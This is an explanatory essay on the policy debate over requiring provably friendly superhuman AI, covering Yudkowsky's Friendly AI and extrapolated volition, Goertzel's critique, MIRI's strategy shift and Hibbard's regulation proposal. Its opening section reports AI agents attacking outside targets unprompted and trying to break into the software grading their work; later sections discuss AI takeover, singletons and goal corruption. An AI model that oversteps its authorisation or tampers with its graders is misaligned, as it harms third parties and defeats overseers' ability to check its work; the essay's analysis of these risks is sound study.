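# Should superhuman AI be proved friendly before it is built? The political case for and against

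## What is being chosen between

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work. One extreme policy would forbid anyone to build such a system until its makers have shown that it is safe for humanity, ideally by mathematical proof. The opposite extreme would let developers build whatever they choose and repair faults as they appear. The dispute goes back at least to 2001, when the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long design study for what he called Friendly AI. Most proposals since then fall between these extremes.

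For two decades superhuman AI was hypothetical, but in autumn 2026 the choice became practical. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had attacked outside targets without being asked to, and had tried to break into the software that graded their work. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct rival of OpenAI, but he concedes that Anthropic has had similar, milder incidents. By the end of November Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Days later Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026,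 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### The terms

Yudkowsky defines friendliness as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) quote this definition in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and add that some writers use "friendly AI" more narrowly, for Yudkowsky's own kind of design, in which every goal derives from the single goal of benefiting humans. The broad sense suits a political discussion better. In that sense, a friendly AI is one that reliably acts in humanity's interests, whatever its design. Later writers usually call such an AI "aligned". People disagree about what humanity's interests are. They might be people's present wishes, or their extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.

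An AI is provably friendly if there is a mathematical proof that it will stay friendly, given stated assumptions about the system and the world. The proof's value depends on those assumptions and on the specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. For example, a bank might prove that its software never releases money without two signatures, but the proof wouldn't protect it from a thief who has obtained both.

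*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes superintelligence as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary advances across much of the economy. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that the order uses the statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. The debate about superhuman AI concerns the older and much narrower meaning.

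Under unconstrained development, only general law and their own choices limit developers, who don't have to pass a safety test first. A company may still be held liable for harm it has done. A friendliness-first regime is any arrangement that forbids building or releasing superhuman AI until someone has shown that it meets a set standard of safety. Proof is the strictest standard, but a regime could require a weaker one.

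### Between the poles

Many policies lie between these two. A government can subsidise safety research without forbidding anything. It can require disclosure, so that developers must report their tests and known risks but may proceed whatever the results. Under licensing, developers need an authority's approval before they train or release a system. Pacing slows development without halting it, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. A ban forbids superintelligence outright, either permanently or until its advocates meet some condition. Under the last option, a single project builds superintelligence on everyone's behalf and all others must abstain. These policies run roughly from least to most public power over developers, but not necessarily from least to most safe, because the single project still builds superintelligence.

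Voluntary promises are close to the unconstrained end of the range. On the day of the renaming order, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and summarizes the arrangement as one in which the companies are to police themselves.

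### The argument for friendliness first

The basic case has five premises, all of which appear in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey.

1. People may build AI far more capable than themselves, and it may gain power quickly.
2. Such a system could do terrible harm without hostility. Extra resources and its own survival would help it towards almost any goal, so it would tend to pursue both, whatever the effect on people.
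3. Nobody knows how to write human values down completely.
4. Once the system is more powerful than its makers, they may be unable to correct it.
5. A few safe systems are not enough. Nearly all must be safe, or something must stop the others from doing great damage.

If all five hold, the time to find a mistake is before anyone switches the system on, and the rule has to cover everybody.

Two thought experiments support the premise about values. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply. A machine with nearly every human value but no liking for novelty might fill a solar system with minds that repeat one excellent experience forever. These deliberately extreme cases make it plausible that a small omission could matter enormously, but not that real training methods would produce such omissions.

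The speed of AI progress matters more. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish a hard takeoff, in which an AI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, from a soft one that leaves people time to intervene as the machines improve. Developers could solve problems one by one in a soft takeoff, which weakens the case for proof in advance. They give two reasons not to count on having that time. Several competing AIs might emerge, and the least scrupulous could win. A slow start might also turn fast. If human work is the bottleneck in AI research, automating half of it at most doubles the speed, which looks harmless, but automating 99 per cent could multiply the speed a hundredfold. This is why Amodei's report about the summer of 2026 matters. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive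 self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without limit.

Not everyone accepts the premises. The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI might make the economy double in months, but he still expects mainly an economic transition, comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The computing ethicist Blay Whitby has argued that AI would have no particular motive to act against people. The OpenAI incident counts somewhat against Whitby, since the agents attacked third parties without being instructed to. But it isn't evidence that people would be unable to correct a stronger system, and the argument depends mostly on that premise.

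### The argument from power and delay

Opponents can accept that the danger is real and still reject the rule. They start from the last premise above, that one unsafe system is enough for disaster. If so, the rule has to bind every capable developer in every country, and somebody must be able to find out who is building what and stop those who refuse to comply. Bostrom and colleagues say that in the worst case this could require worldwide surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a singleton. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, able to block any threat to its supremacy. It could be a state, an alliance or an AI.

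Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want such measures to be available if the alternative is catastrophe, but they also describe why people might fear them. Governments have always needed the cooperation of officials, soldiers and much of the public. Automated security and surveillance could free a regime from that need and let it take more of the national output and control citizens in finer detail. An authority with the power to stop all unsafe AI would be well placed to become such a regime, particularly if it kept advanced AI for its own use.

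Waiting also does harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented, though a short delay would mean far fewer if the cures are thirty years away anyway. The harm also depends on whose interests count. A few years hardly matter for the very long future, but they may determine whether someone who is old or ill now survives, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might bring the means to stop ageing. Amodei also warns that if a delay binds only some developers, authoritarian states may develop powerful AI first.

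Both arguments rest on fear of a power that nobody can correct afterwards. People who want proof of friendliness before a superhuman AI is built fear that the AI will be that power, while their opponents fear that whoever enforces the requirement will be. People with the same values can disagree sharply because they differ on how likely each outcome is.

### Proof, prudence and authority

People in this dispute tend to conflate three questions. The first is the technical question of whether anyone can prove a superhuman AI safe. That depends on whether people can define "safe" precisely and then reason rigorously about a system that has learned its behaviour from data. The second is whether it is wise to wait for a proof, which depends on the risks and drawbacks just described. The third is who has the legitimate authority to impose the wait or end it.

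Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person who thinks proof is impossible may conclude that nobody should ever build superintelligence, or that society should accept weaker evidence. Amodei (2026) takes the second view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that risks can never fall to zero but that the right choices can make them very small. Someone else may think a proof is feasible and worth waiting for, but deny that one company or one government should decide when the rest of the world has waited long enough.

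Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the question of authority with a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence whether or not she agreed to it. They infer that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. That seems right but incomplete, because compensating her afterward would give her no say in whether anyone took the risk.

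### Criteria for judging a policy

Bostrom and colleagues want to compare policies without first choosing a political philosophy, so they assume superintelligence will arrive this century and ask which features of policy would then matter more than they do now. They group the answers under four headings.

Efficiency concerns the size of the gains. A good policy leads to safe superintelligence, and soon enough for people now alive to benefit. It encourages caution, avoids chaos and keeps drastic measures in reserve. Allocation concerns who receives wealth and power. Everyone exposed to the risk should get a share of the benefit, and power should not become needlessly concentrated. Population concerns digital minds, which people might mistreat on a huge scale, or copy to win elections. A proof that AI is friendly to humans would not address the mistreatment. Process concerns how decisions are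 made. They should be made with wisdom and technical understanding, under rules that can adapt, and fast enough to keep up with events.

Their "vector field" method is easiest to follow through their own example, economic equality. The method starts with the weight someone gives to equality today and looks for the weight the same person should give it in the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. Suppose that 5 per cent of world output were enough to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. With the population of 2018, that would require a world economy of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times that of 2017, or roughly six doublings. A guaranteed income today would be much smaller, take a larger share of output and discourage work. Those objections would be much weaker in the richer world. A person who cares only a little about equality now therefore has reason to support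 the payment, and a committed egalitarian has more reason than before. Both move in the same direction from different starting points, like wind arrows on a weather map.

The method works only where the arrows agree, as its inventors admit, and they often disagree on the choice between friendliness first and unconstrained development. Superintelligence makes both safety and speed more valuable. It also strengthens both the case for a body that can act decisively for the whole world and the case against concentrated power. One criterion bears directly on the middle of the range. Bostrom and colleagues want institutions that can decide quickly or, failing that, a capacity to slow developments until institutions catch up. AI is now developing much faster than institutions act. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years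 ago and now write most of the software at the leading AI firms. Governments commonly take years to negotiate and ratify a single treaty.

### Five questions for any proposal

The criteria are too abstract to rank actual plans, but they yield five questions that every plan has to answer.

1. *What must a developer show, and to whom?* A demand for safety is empty until someone fixes the standard, whether proof, tests or expert judgement. The examiner also has to understand the evidence. Officials who cannot follow a technical argument can only choose between experts who contradict each other.

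2. *Who decides?* It might be the developer, a regulator, a legislature, a group of states or even an AI. The choice determines who can overrule a bad decision, and whether the people who bear the risk have any voice in it.

3. *Who is bound?* A rule for one country or a few companies leaves their rivals free. It may also feed a race dynamic, in which developers cut safety work because the first to finish wins.

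4. *What does waiting cost, and who pays?* The bill includes cures and growth that arrive late. It also includes any advantage that passes to developers outside the rule, and it grows if the plan sets no date or condition for the wait to end.

5. *What does failure look like?* An unsafe system may pass the test, or someone may build one in secret. The authority may abuse its power, or keep a safe and useful technology from people indefinitely. Some of these failures leave time for a second attempt, so the odds of failure are only part of the comparison between two plans.

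## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a provably friendly AI first

Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity, in 2000. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It planned for a small private team to work out how to make an AI friendly and keep it friendly, and then to build the first superintelligence before anyone else built an unsafe one. The plan needed no law or permission, and it bound only the institute, so it was not a friendliness-first regime.

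### Why the plan left governments out

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected regulation, mainly because he thought legislators would require the wrong things. Nearly all the proposals he had heard called for unbreakable restraints, like Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may never harm a human. He thought restraints would fail against an AI that had stopped wanting to be friendly. He also thought a legislature or review board would probably force the popular theory on researchers who knew better. He allowed that a board might do some good if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board, but the board's mistakes would then bind all the other projects too.

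Yudkowsky also thought a friendliness law would be hard to enforce. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in self-contained parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that looks modular but isn't. Similarly, an inspector might confirm that an AI had certain design features, but could hardly confirm that its programmers hadn't fooled themselves about the goals they were teaching it. He concluded that no law could be both checkable in court and sufficient to guarantee a friendly AI.

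This is a good objection to a statute that prescribes a design. It is weaker against a rule that makes developers submit their systems to independent tests, because such a rule need not prescribe any design. Yudkowsky's alternative also rested on a guess that the brightest researchers would run the most advanced projects and would be the most likely to handle friendliness well. He gave no evidence that researchers who are better at building AI are also more careful about its goals.

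He thought a general agreement not to build AI, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in 2000, was impossible. He expected computing power to keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of uncooperative states, then factions, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement. In his view, anyone who thought the world could give up AI should first test the idea by getting it to give up nuclear weapons.

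Cheap computing was also his reason to hurry. The more computing power developers have, the less they need to understand to build an AI, but he saw no reason why making the AI friendly should become easier. Delay would therefore increase the danger. He wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after AI of any kind became feasible, which is nearly the opposite of what people now mean by putting safety first.

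The plan also required that a careful team be able to win the race. Yudkowsky expected friendliness to take at most a tenth as much programming work as the rest of the AI, so talent and funding would matter more than the extra work of safety. But he thought that if computing power became so plentiful that developers could evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it, friendliness would take up most of the work and a project that skipped it would win. In that case, humanity might survive having ten leading projects but not a hundred. Present-day AI looks more like this case than the one he planned for, since developers use enormous computing power to adjust systems whose inner workings nobody designed.

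Yudkowsky guessed that success would lead to a "Sysop", a single friendly superintelligence that would act as a kind of operating system for the solar system and intervene only to prevent coercion. He reasoned that if every new superintelligence ran its own independent territory, one would eventually turn out to be an aggressor, and another might torture its inhabitants behind defences that nobody could breach. The Sysop would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Yudkowsky did not expect it to abuse its power, because he thought that tendency was a product of human evolution. He added that the programmers should leave the choice of arrangement to the AI, which would pick whichever one it predicted would work best.

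### Extrapolated volition

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described what the AI should try to do. Yudkowsky thought the technical problems were harder and more urgent, and regarded argument about the AI's goals as a distraction. Members of his mailing list had to donate at least $10 to the institute before they could speculate about what the AI would decide.

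Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The AI would model the minds of everyone alive and work out what they would want after several changes of this kind.

People would know more, as in Fred's case. They would also think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. People would also be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred hates Steve and decides to kill him, sincerely believing that this will protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would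 be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". The model would include their influence on one another instead of simulating each person's decisions in isolation.

The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agreed, and it would use three quantities to judge how far to trust them. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is only a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At a short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, you would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

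Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake, for reasons no one can now follow. That may not justify filling present lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecake there is. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

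Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules in the same essay. Two days after writing the first version, he decided that extrapolated volition should be only a starting procedure, used mainly to find out what procedure people would want in its place. Requiring wide agreement for every positive step might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, so he was willing to keep the preference for "no" at the start only if it did not hinder that replacement.

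No one knows whether people's extrapolated wishes would agree at all. Yudkowsky hoped they would because opposing hatreds, such as those between some Israelis and Palestinians, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case he thought the project should stop.

### The political case for it

Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He argued that if they wrote their own moral principles into the AI, they would hijack humanity's destiny, however good their intentions. He asked what advice to give al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. They would ignore advice to adopt liberal values, but they might listen if told to doubt their own wisdom, ask what they would want if they knew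 more, and include everybody else in the calculation. Yudkowsky thought he should follow the same advice.

He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's first goals. If the AI will extrapolate everyone's wishes, and nobody yet knows the result, people don't need to seize the project to protect their values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, calls equal weight for every living person the obvious point to agree on. A reader's comment beneath it objects that one could argue as easily for weighting people by their present influence, or for counting the dead or future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. This is a serious objection because these people are best placed to block or capture the project, and the scheme gives them a reason to do so.

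As a check, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the outcome that the AI predicted and answer only yes or no. The programmers could keep an off switch but could not steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts at defining the procedure, because a team that tried many definitions could pick the result it liked. A good future would probably shock people today, just as an American of 1800 would find much of the year 2000 shocking, including changes that now look like moral progress. The Judge would have to distinguish such a future from a real disaster, and Yudkowsky doubted that he could answer ten such questions correctly himself.

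Minorities would depend heavily on this one person. Yudkowsky conceded that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI to prevent this, because if he chose ten rights he expected to get at least three wrong. Arbital offers a different remedy, in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, could veto everyone else's. After a veto, the AI would try again without the parts of people's minds that would disregard others if given unchecked power. The veto might protect a minority, but it would also bring back the special vote for insiders that Yudkowsky set out to avoid.

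Under the original scheme, the AI would not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because Yudkowsky thought they should work out their own philosophies. People who objected to a decision could not appeal it. He expected direct voting to take over gradually as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, the calculation would include the girl in Azerbaijan from Bostrom's example, but she would have no say in whether the project went ahead. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted elected governments to control such decisions instead. If the theory was wrong, a few researchers' mistake would affect everyone, and there would very likely be no second attempt.

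### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which helped to fund his open-source AI project, OpenCog, in 2008. In 2010 people influenced by the institute filled the comments on his blog with warnings that his work could kill everybody. He replied with an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010). The "Scary Idea" was his name for the institute's claim that building advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this claim, and reconstructed one from four premises.

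1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Such a takeoff will probably end in disaster unless the AI started from a provably friendly design.

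Goertzel found the premise about random minds plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring empathy. In any case, the premise has little bearing on minds that people build on purpose. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. He had no firm opinion on how a takeoff would end if the AI was apparently but not provably friendly. Experiments with early systems would help answer that question.

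He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. Any proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, which scientists may revise, and "friendly" is too vague to turn easily into a mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

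Goertzel proposed to build modest systems such as artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide, knowing much more, whether to go on, pause or build some kind of AI guardian. He worried more about malicious people using early AI than about a sudden takeoff. Like Amodei after him, he stressed that people would die because of delay, and suggested that anyone who held back beneficial AI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma".

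Readers of LessWrong, a web forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote, discussed *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) at length. One argued that the untested parts of complex software nearly always contain faults, so developers who haven't tested whether a self-improving AI will spare humanity should expect faults there too. Another suggested that the AI could fix its own faults during a controlled ascent. But an AI with a fault in its goals would have no reason to fix it, because by those goals nothing is wrong. That is a good answer to anyone who relies on self-repair, but it is less effective against Goertzel's own proposal, under which people would study systems still weak enough to correct.

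Readers in the thread also disagreed about races. One feared, as Sotala and Yampolskiy later did, that the least careful of several competing AIs would win. Another replied that excessive rigour has the same result, because a less rigorous project will finish first. A third proposed using AIs of limited ability to help design a friendly AI, without letting them improve themselves until people had checked the proof. A project that did this might keep the technological lead that a team would probably lose if it refused to build anything before it had a proof.

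When readers asked for one document that set out the full case for the Scary Idea, nobody could produce one. The best offers were a 44-page paper and a collection of links. Goertzel was therefore right about the state of the institute's public case, whether or not its premises were true. He had less basis for naming Bostrom among the experts who rejected the idea. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) described Bostrom as arguing that AI might pose a major existential risk and should be heavily regulated, perhaps even restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers.

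In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, listed what he and Goertzel agreed on. Both thought that AI would probably arrive within the century and could destroy humanity, that a good outcome would take careful effort, and that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. They disagreed about how far ideal mathematics applies to real machines. Muehlhauser wanted to build an AI as an approximation to perfect probabilistic reasoning. Goertzel answered that the theorems supporting that ideal assume unlimited computing power. If he was right, a proof about an ideal reasoner might reveal little about any machine that people could build. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) concluded that a guarantee of friendliness was unlikely, but that developers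 still had options other than holding AI back or plunging ahead recklessly.

### Ten per cent against forty

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (January 2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala argued that a team willing to use imperfect methods would build advanced AI sooner than a team waiting for a perfect theory. They concluded that the institute should put some effort into partial safety measures that other developers could use. They granted that pursuing a provably friendly design, though unlikely to succeed, might still be right if the first advanced AI was certain to take off almost at once, but nobody knew that it was.

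They imagined a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety, and compared it with a 40 per cent chance of achieving measures that offer only a 40 per cent promise of safety. If any failure means disaster, the chances of a safe outcome are:

- complete safety: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- partial safety: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

The modest programme is better on these figures, but Fox and Sotala wanted both. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently and the partial measures serve as a fallback, the combined chance of success is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 0.24. This assumes that neither effort takes people or money from the other, which was doubtful for an institute with very few researchers.

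Yudkowsky rejected the second 40 per cent. He had seen many ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40 per cent chance of working, and he believed the true chance was zero. If so, the modest programme has no chance of succeeding, and a 10 per cent chance is much better. He argued that people who settle for a partial solution never examine the problem closely enough to discover that their design is hopeless.

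His main reason was that small risks accumulate. Suppose that an AI modifies itself *n* times, and that each change has a probability *p* of corrupting its goals. If the changes are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Yudkowsky spoke of a billion modifications, which gives these results:

| Chance that one change corrupts the goals | Chance of at least one failure in a billion changes |
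|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | about 1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 10% |
| 1 in a billion | about 63% |
| 1 in a million | almost exactly 100% |

In the last row, the chance of escaping failure is about 5 in 10^435. Even the 40 per cent chance of safety would require each change to go wrong less than once in a billion times. Testing could hardly establish such a rate, since 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. If the assumptions hold, this is a powerful argument for proof.

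The weak assumption is that each change carries an independent risk. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a design is sound, meaning no change ever corrupts its goals, and a 60 per cent chance that it has a flaw which corrupts them in one change in a million. The average risk per change is then 6 in 10 million, and for a billion changes the formula gives an almost certain disaster. The real chance is about 60 per cent, because only a flawed design can fail. The risk may also shrink as the AI gets better at checking its work. If the first change carries a 1 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however many changes there are.

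Yudkowsky's own method was meant to keep each modification from carrying an independent risk. He hoped exact methods could do this because a computer chip is highly predictable. The danger would then not grow with the number of modifications, but some would remain, mainly from a possible mistake in the proof or its assumptions. A cryptography researcher who broadly supported Yudkowsky recalled a theorem in a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to put it into practice.

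The formula fits today's trained models poorly. Developers train a language model by making a vast number of small adjustments to its internal numbers; the model does not rewrite its own program a billion times. The same data and scoring rules guide all the adjustments, so a mistake in the scoring can push many of them in the same wrong direction. The number of adjustments is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

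It makes more sense to count generations of models, particularly if AI systems are helping to build their successors, as Amodei reports. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a fault that nobody notices and that later generations inherit. After ten generations, the chance of such a fault is about 40 per cent. That chance is alarming, but the fault is far from certain, and developers can run tests between generations. Yudkowsky's remedy has held up less well than his warning, because a trained model has no clearly written goal that a proof could show will be preserved.

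If two safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together only one time in a hundred. One participant in the 2013 discussion defended layers of protection for this reason. Another answered that a superhuman AI would almost certainly find a single weakness that defeated them all, and that two layers might therefore be little better than one. The benefit of layering depends on how different the safeguards are and how capable the AI is, and neither participant had evidence about that.

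### How the institute gave up the plan

Fox and Sotala asked why anyone should expect the institute to finish first. Someone replied for the institute that nobody should, and that its design "probably won't" be ahead. The respondent added that complete proofs of friendliness were impossible and that any real system would need several layers of safety. The institute still hoped to influence whoever built advanced AI, but it no longer promised to build it first or to prove it safe.

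Extrapolated volition also stopped being the goal for the first superintelligence. Arbital describes it as a target for a second AI, because it is so complicated and open-ended that nobody is likely to get it right on the first attempt. The first should be a "Task AGI", a system that does a limited job, in this case removing the immediate danger so that people have time to think. This is technically easier, but a small group would still be taking a drastic step on behalf of everyone else.

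A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 shows how easily the details could go wrong. It concerns Bostrom's proposal to settle moral disagreements by negotiation, in which each party has a random chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the others, the expected value of the lottery is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would concede almost anything to avoid the lottery, so the 1 per cent could take control of the future. Yudkowsky, who credited the point to Thomas Cederborg, wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement extrapolated volition.

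MIRI's leaders announced at the end of 2020 that the main research effort they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, published a new strategy that put policy first, public communication second and technical research third. MIRI now thought it extremely unlikely that researchers would learn to align superhuman AI in time to prevent a catastrophe. The release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss human extinction, which gave MIRI some hope of a political solution. MIRI has since drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, although in 2001 Yudkowsky had thought humanity was too divided for such an agreement to work.

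## Bill Hibbard's case for regulation by elected governments

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) could not leave politics out of its guidelines. He objected above all to Yudkowsky's trust in the brightest researchers. He expected researchers to have little say, because whoever owned the computers would decide what the AI was for. The institute, since renamed MIRI, turned to politics about twenty years later.

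### Why owners would set the AI's values

Hibbard thought individual researchers would have the important ideas, but wealthy organisations would soon get hold of them. Researchers would publish their work, sell it or be hired to do it, or a government would seize it. The most powerful AI would then run on a $5 billion computer rather than a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Corporations would train their AI to pursue profit, and governments would train theirs to pursue political and military power.

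Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, cited a precedent for the government seizing an AI. In 1977 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, tried to patent an encryption device, and the American government threatened him with prison if he continued or publicised the work. Hibbard expected the government to treat a small group with a working AI the same way. He added that it later more or less gave up suppressing cryptography research, so the precedent also suggests that such control may not last.

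Hibbard feared machines that could form close relationships with huge numbers of people. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagines a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion, all connected to one server. The server learns who influences whom, in more detail than any human could follow. The chief executive can't give it sensible instructions about things he doesn't understand, so he tells it to maximise profits. The server will then do harm whenever it finds a way that is profitable and has no legal consequences.

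*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) argues that people's roughly equal intelligence helped to replace slavery and monarchy with more equal societies. Machines would end that rough equality, and automated weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Hibbard thought elected governments could prevent this by regulating what the machines were built to value. But lobbyists usually decide questions that voters ignore, so he also wanted a broad public movement like those for consumer safety and the environment.

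In an email of 26 May 2003, Hibbard compared regulation with the alternatives. He thought a ban would fail because people want wealth without work, and because advancing technology would make illegal AI easier to build. He put the probability of unsafe AI close to 1 if nobody regulated AI. He based this figure on his belief that even well-meaning owners would compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons, not on a calculation.

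### The draft regulation

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said no one who had proposed regulating AI had managed this. Hibbard replied on 29 May with a one-sentence rule that any device that learns, and can perform at least *N* mathematical operations a second, must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value (what a learning system is rewarded for). Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the program's output would serve as the reward.

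Hibbard guessed that *N* should be about 10^15. He thought that dangerous AI would need more than that, and that harmless programs above the limit could apply for exemptions. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, does roughly 10^15 operations a second. He also suggested ending open sales of chips with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N*, which would now cover the chips in ordinary smartphones.

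Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build powerful learning machines, though the project might include several competing designs. Chips would detect when they were working together in a large cluster and would stop unless the owner had an inspection certificate. The police would cultivate informers among AI designers. Under the milder version, private projects could obtain licences, but inspectors would sit in their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that the machine complied. In both versions, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, would oversee the reviews.

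This regime still puts friendliness first, but it relies on inspectors' judgement instead of proof. Hibbard doubted that proof was possible. In 2005 he pointed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. This objection is weak because the theorem doesn't imply that the safety of a particular program is one of those statements. His book argues more convincingly that a design good enough to be ethical would probably be complicated, and that complicated designs tend to contain errors. He recommended running a proposed AI in a simulated world, examining the results only after the simulation had finished so that the AI could not bargain with its testers, and publishing the findings.

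Enforcement would need to last only until the first safe superintelligence existed. After that, Hibbard trusted safe AIs to design and check their successors. Voters would therefore control the most important decision, but they might be unable to reverse it, much as people might be under Yudkowsky's plan.

### What was wrong with happiness

Hibbard had first proposed this value in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), where he compared the AI's attitude with a mother's love for her children. By 2005 he had changed the aim to long-term life satisfaction, so that the AI would not pander to immediate pleasure. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he also wanted it to prioritize the least happy people. He noticed that such a machine might kill anyone whose misery it could not relieve. To remove this incentive, he suggested that it count the dead as maximally unhappy.

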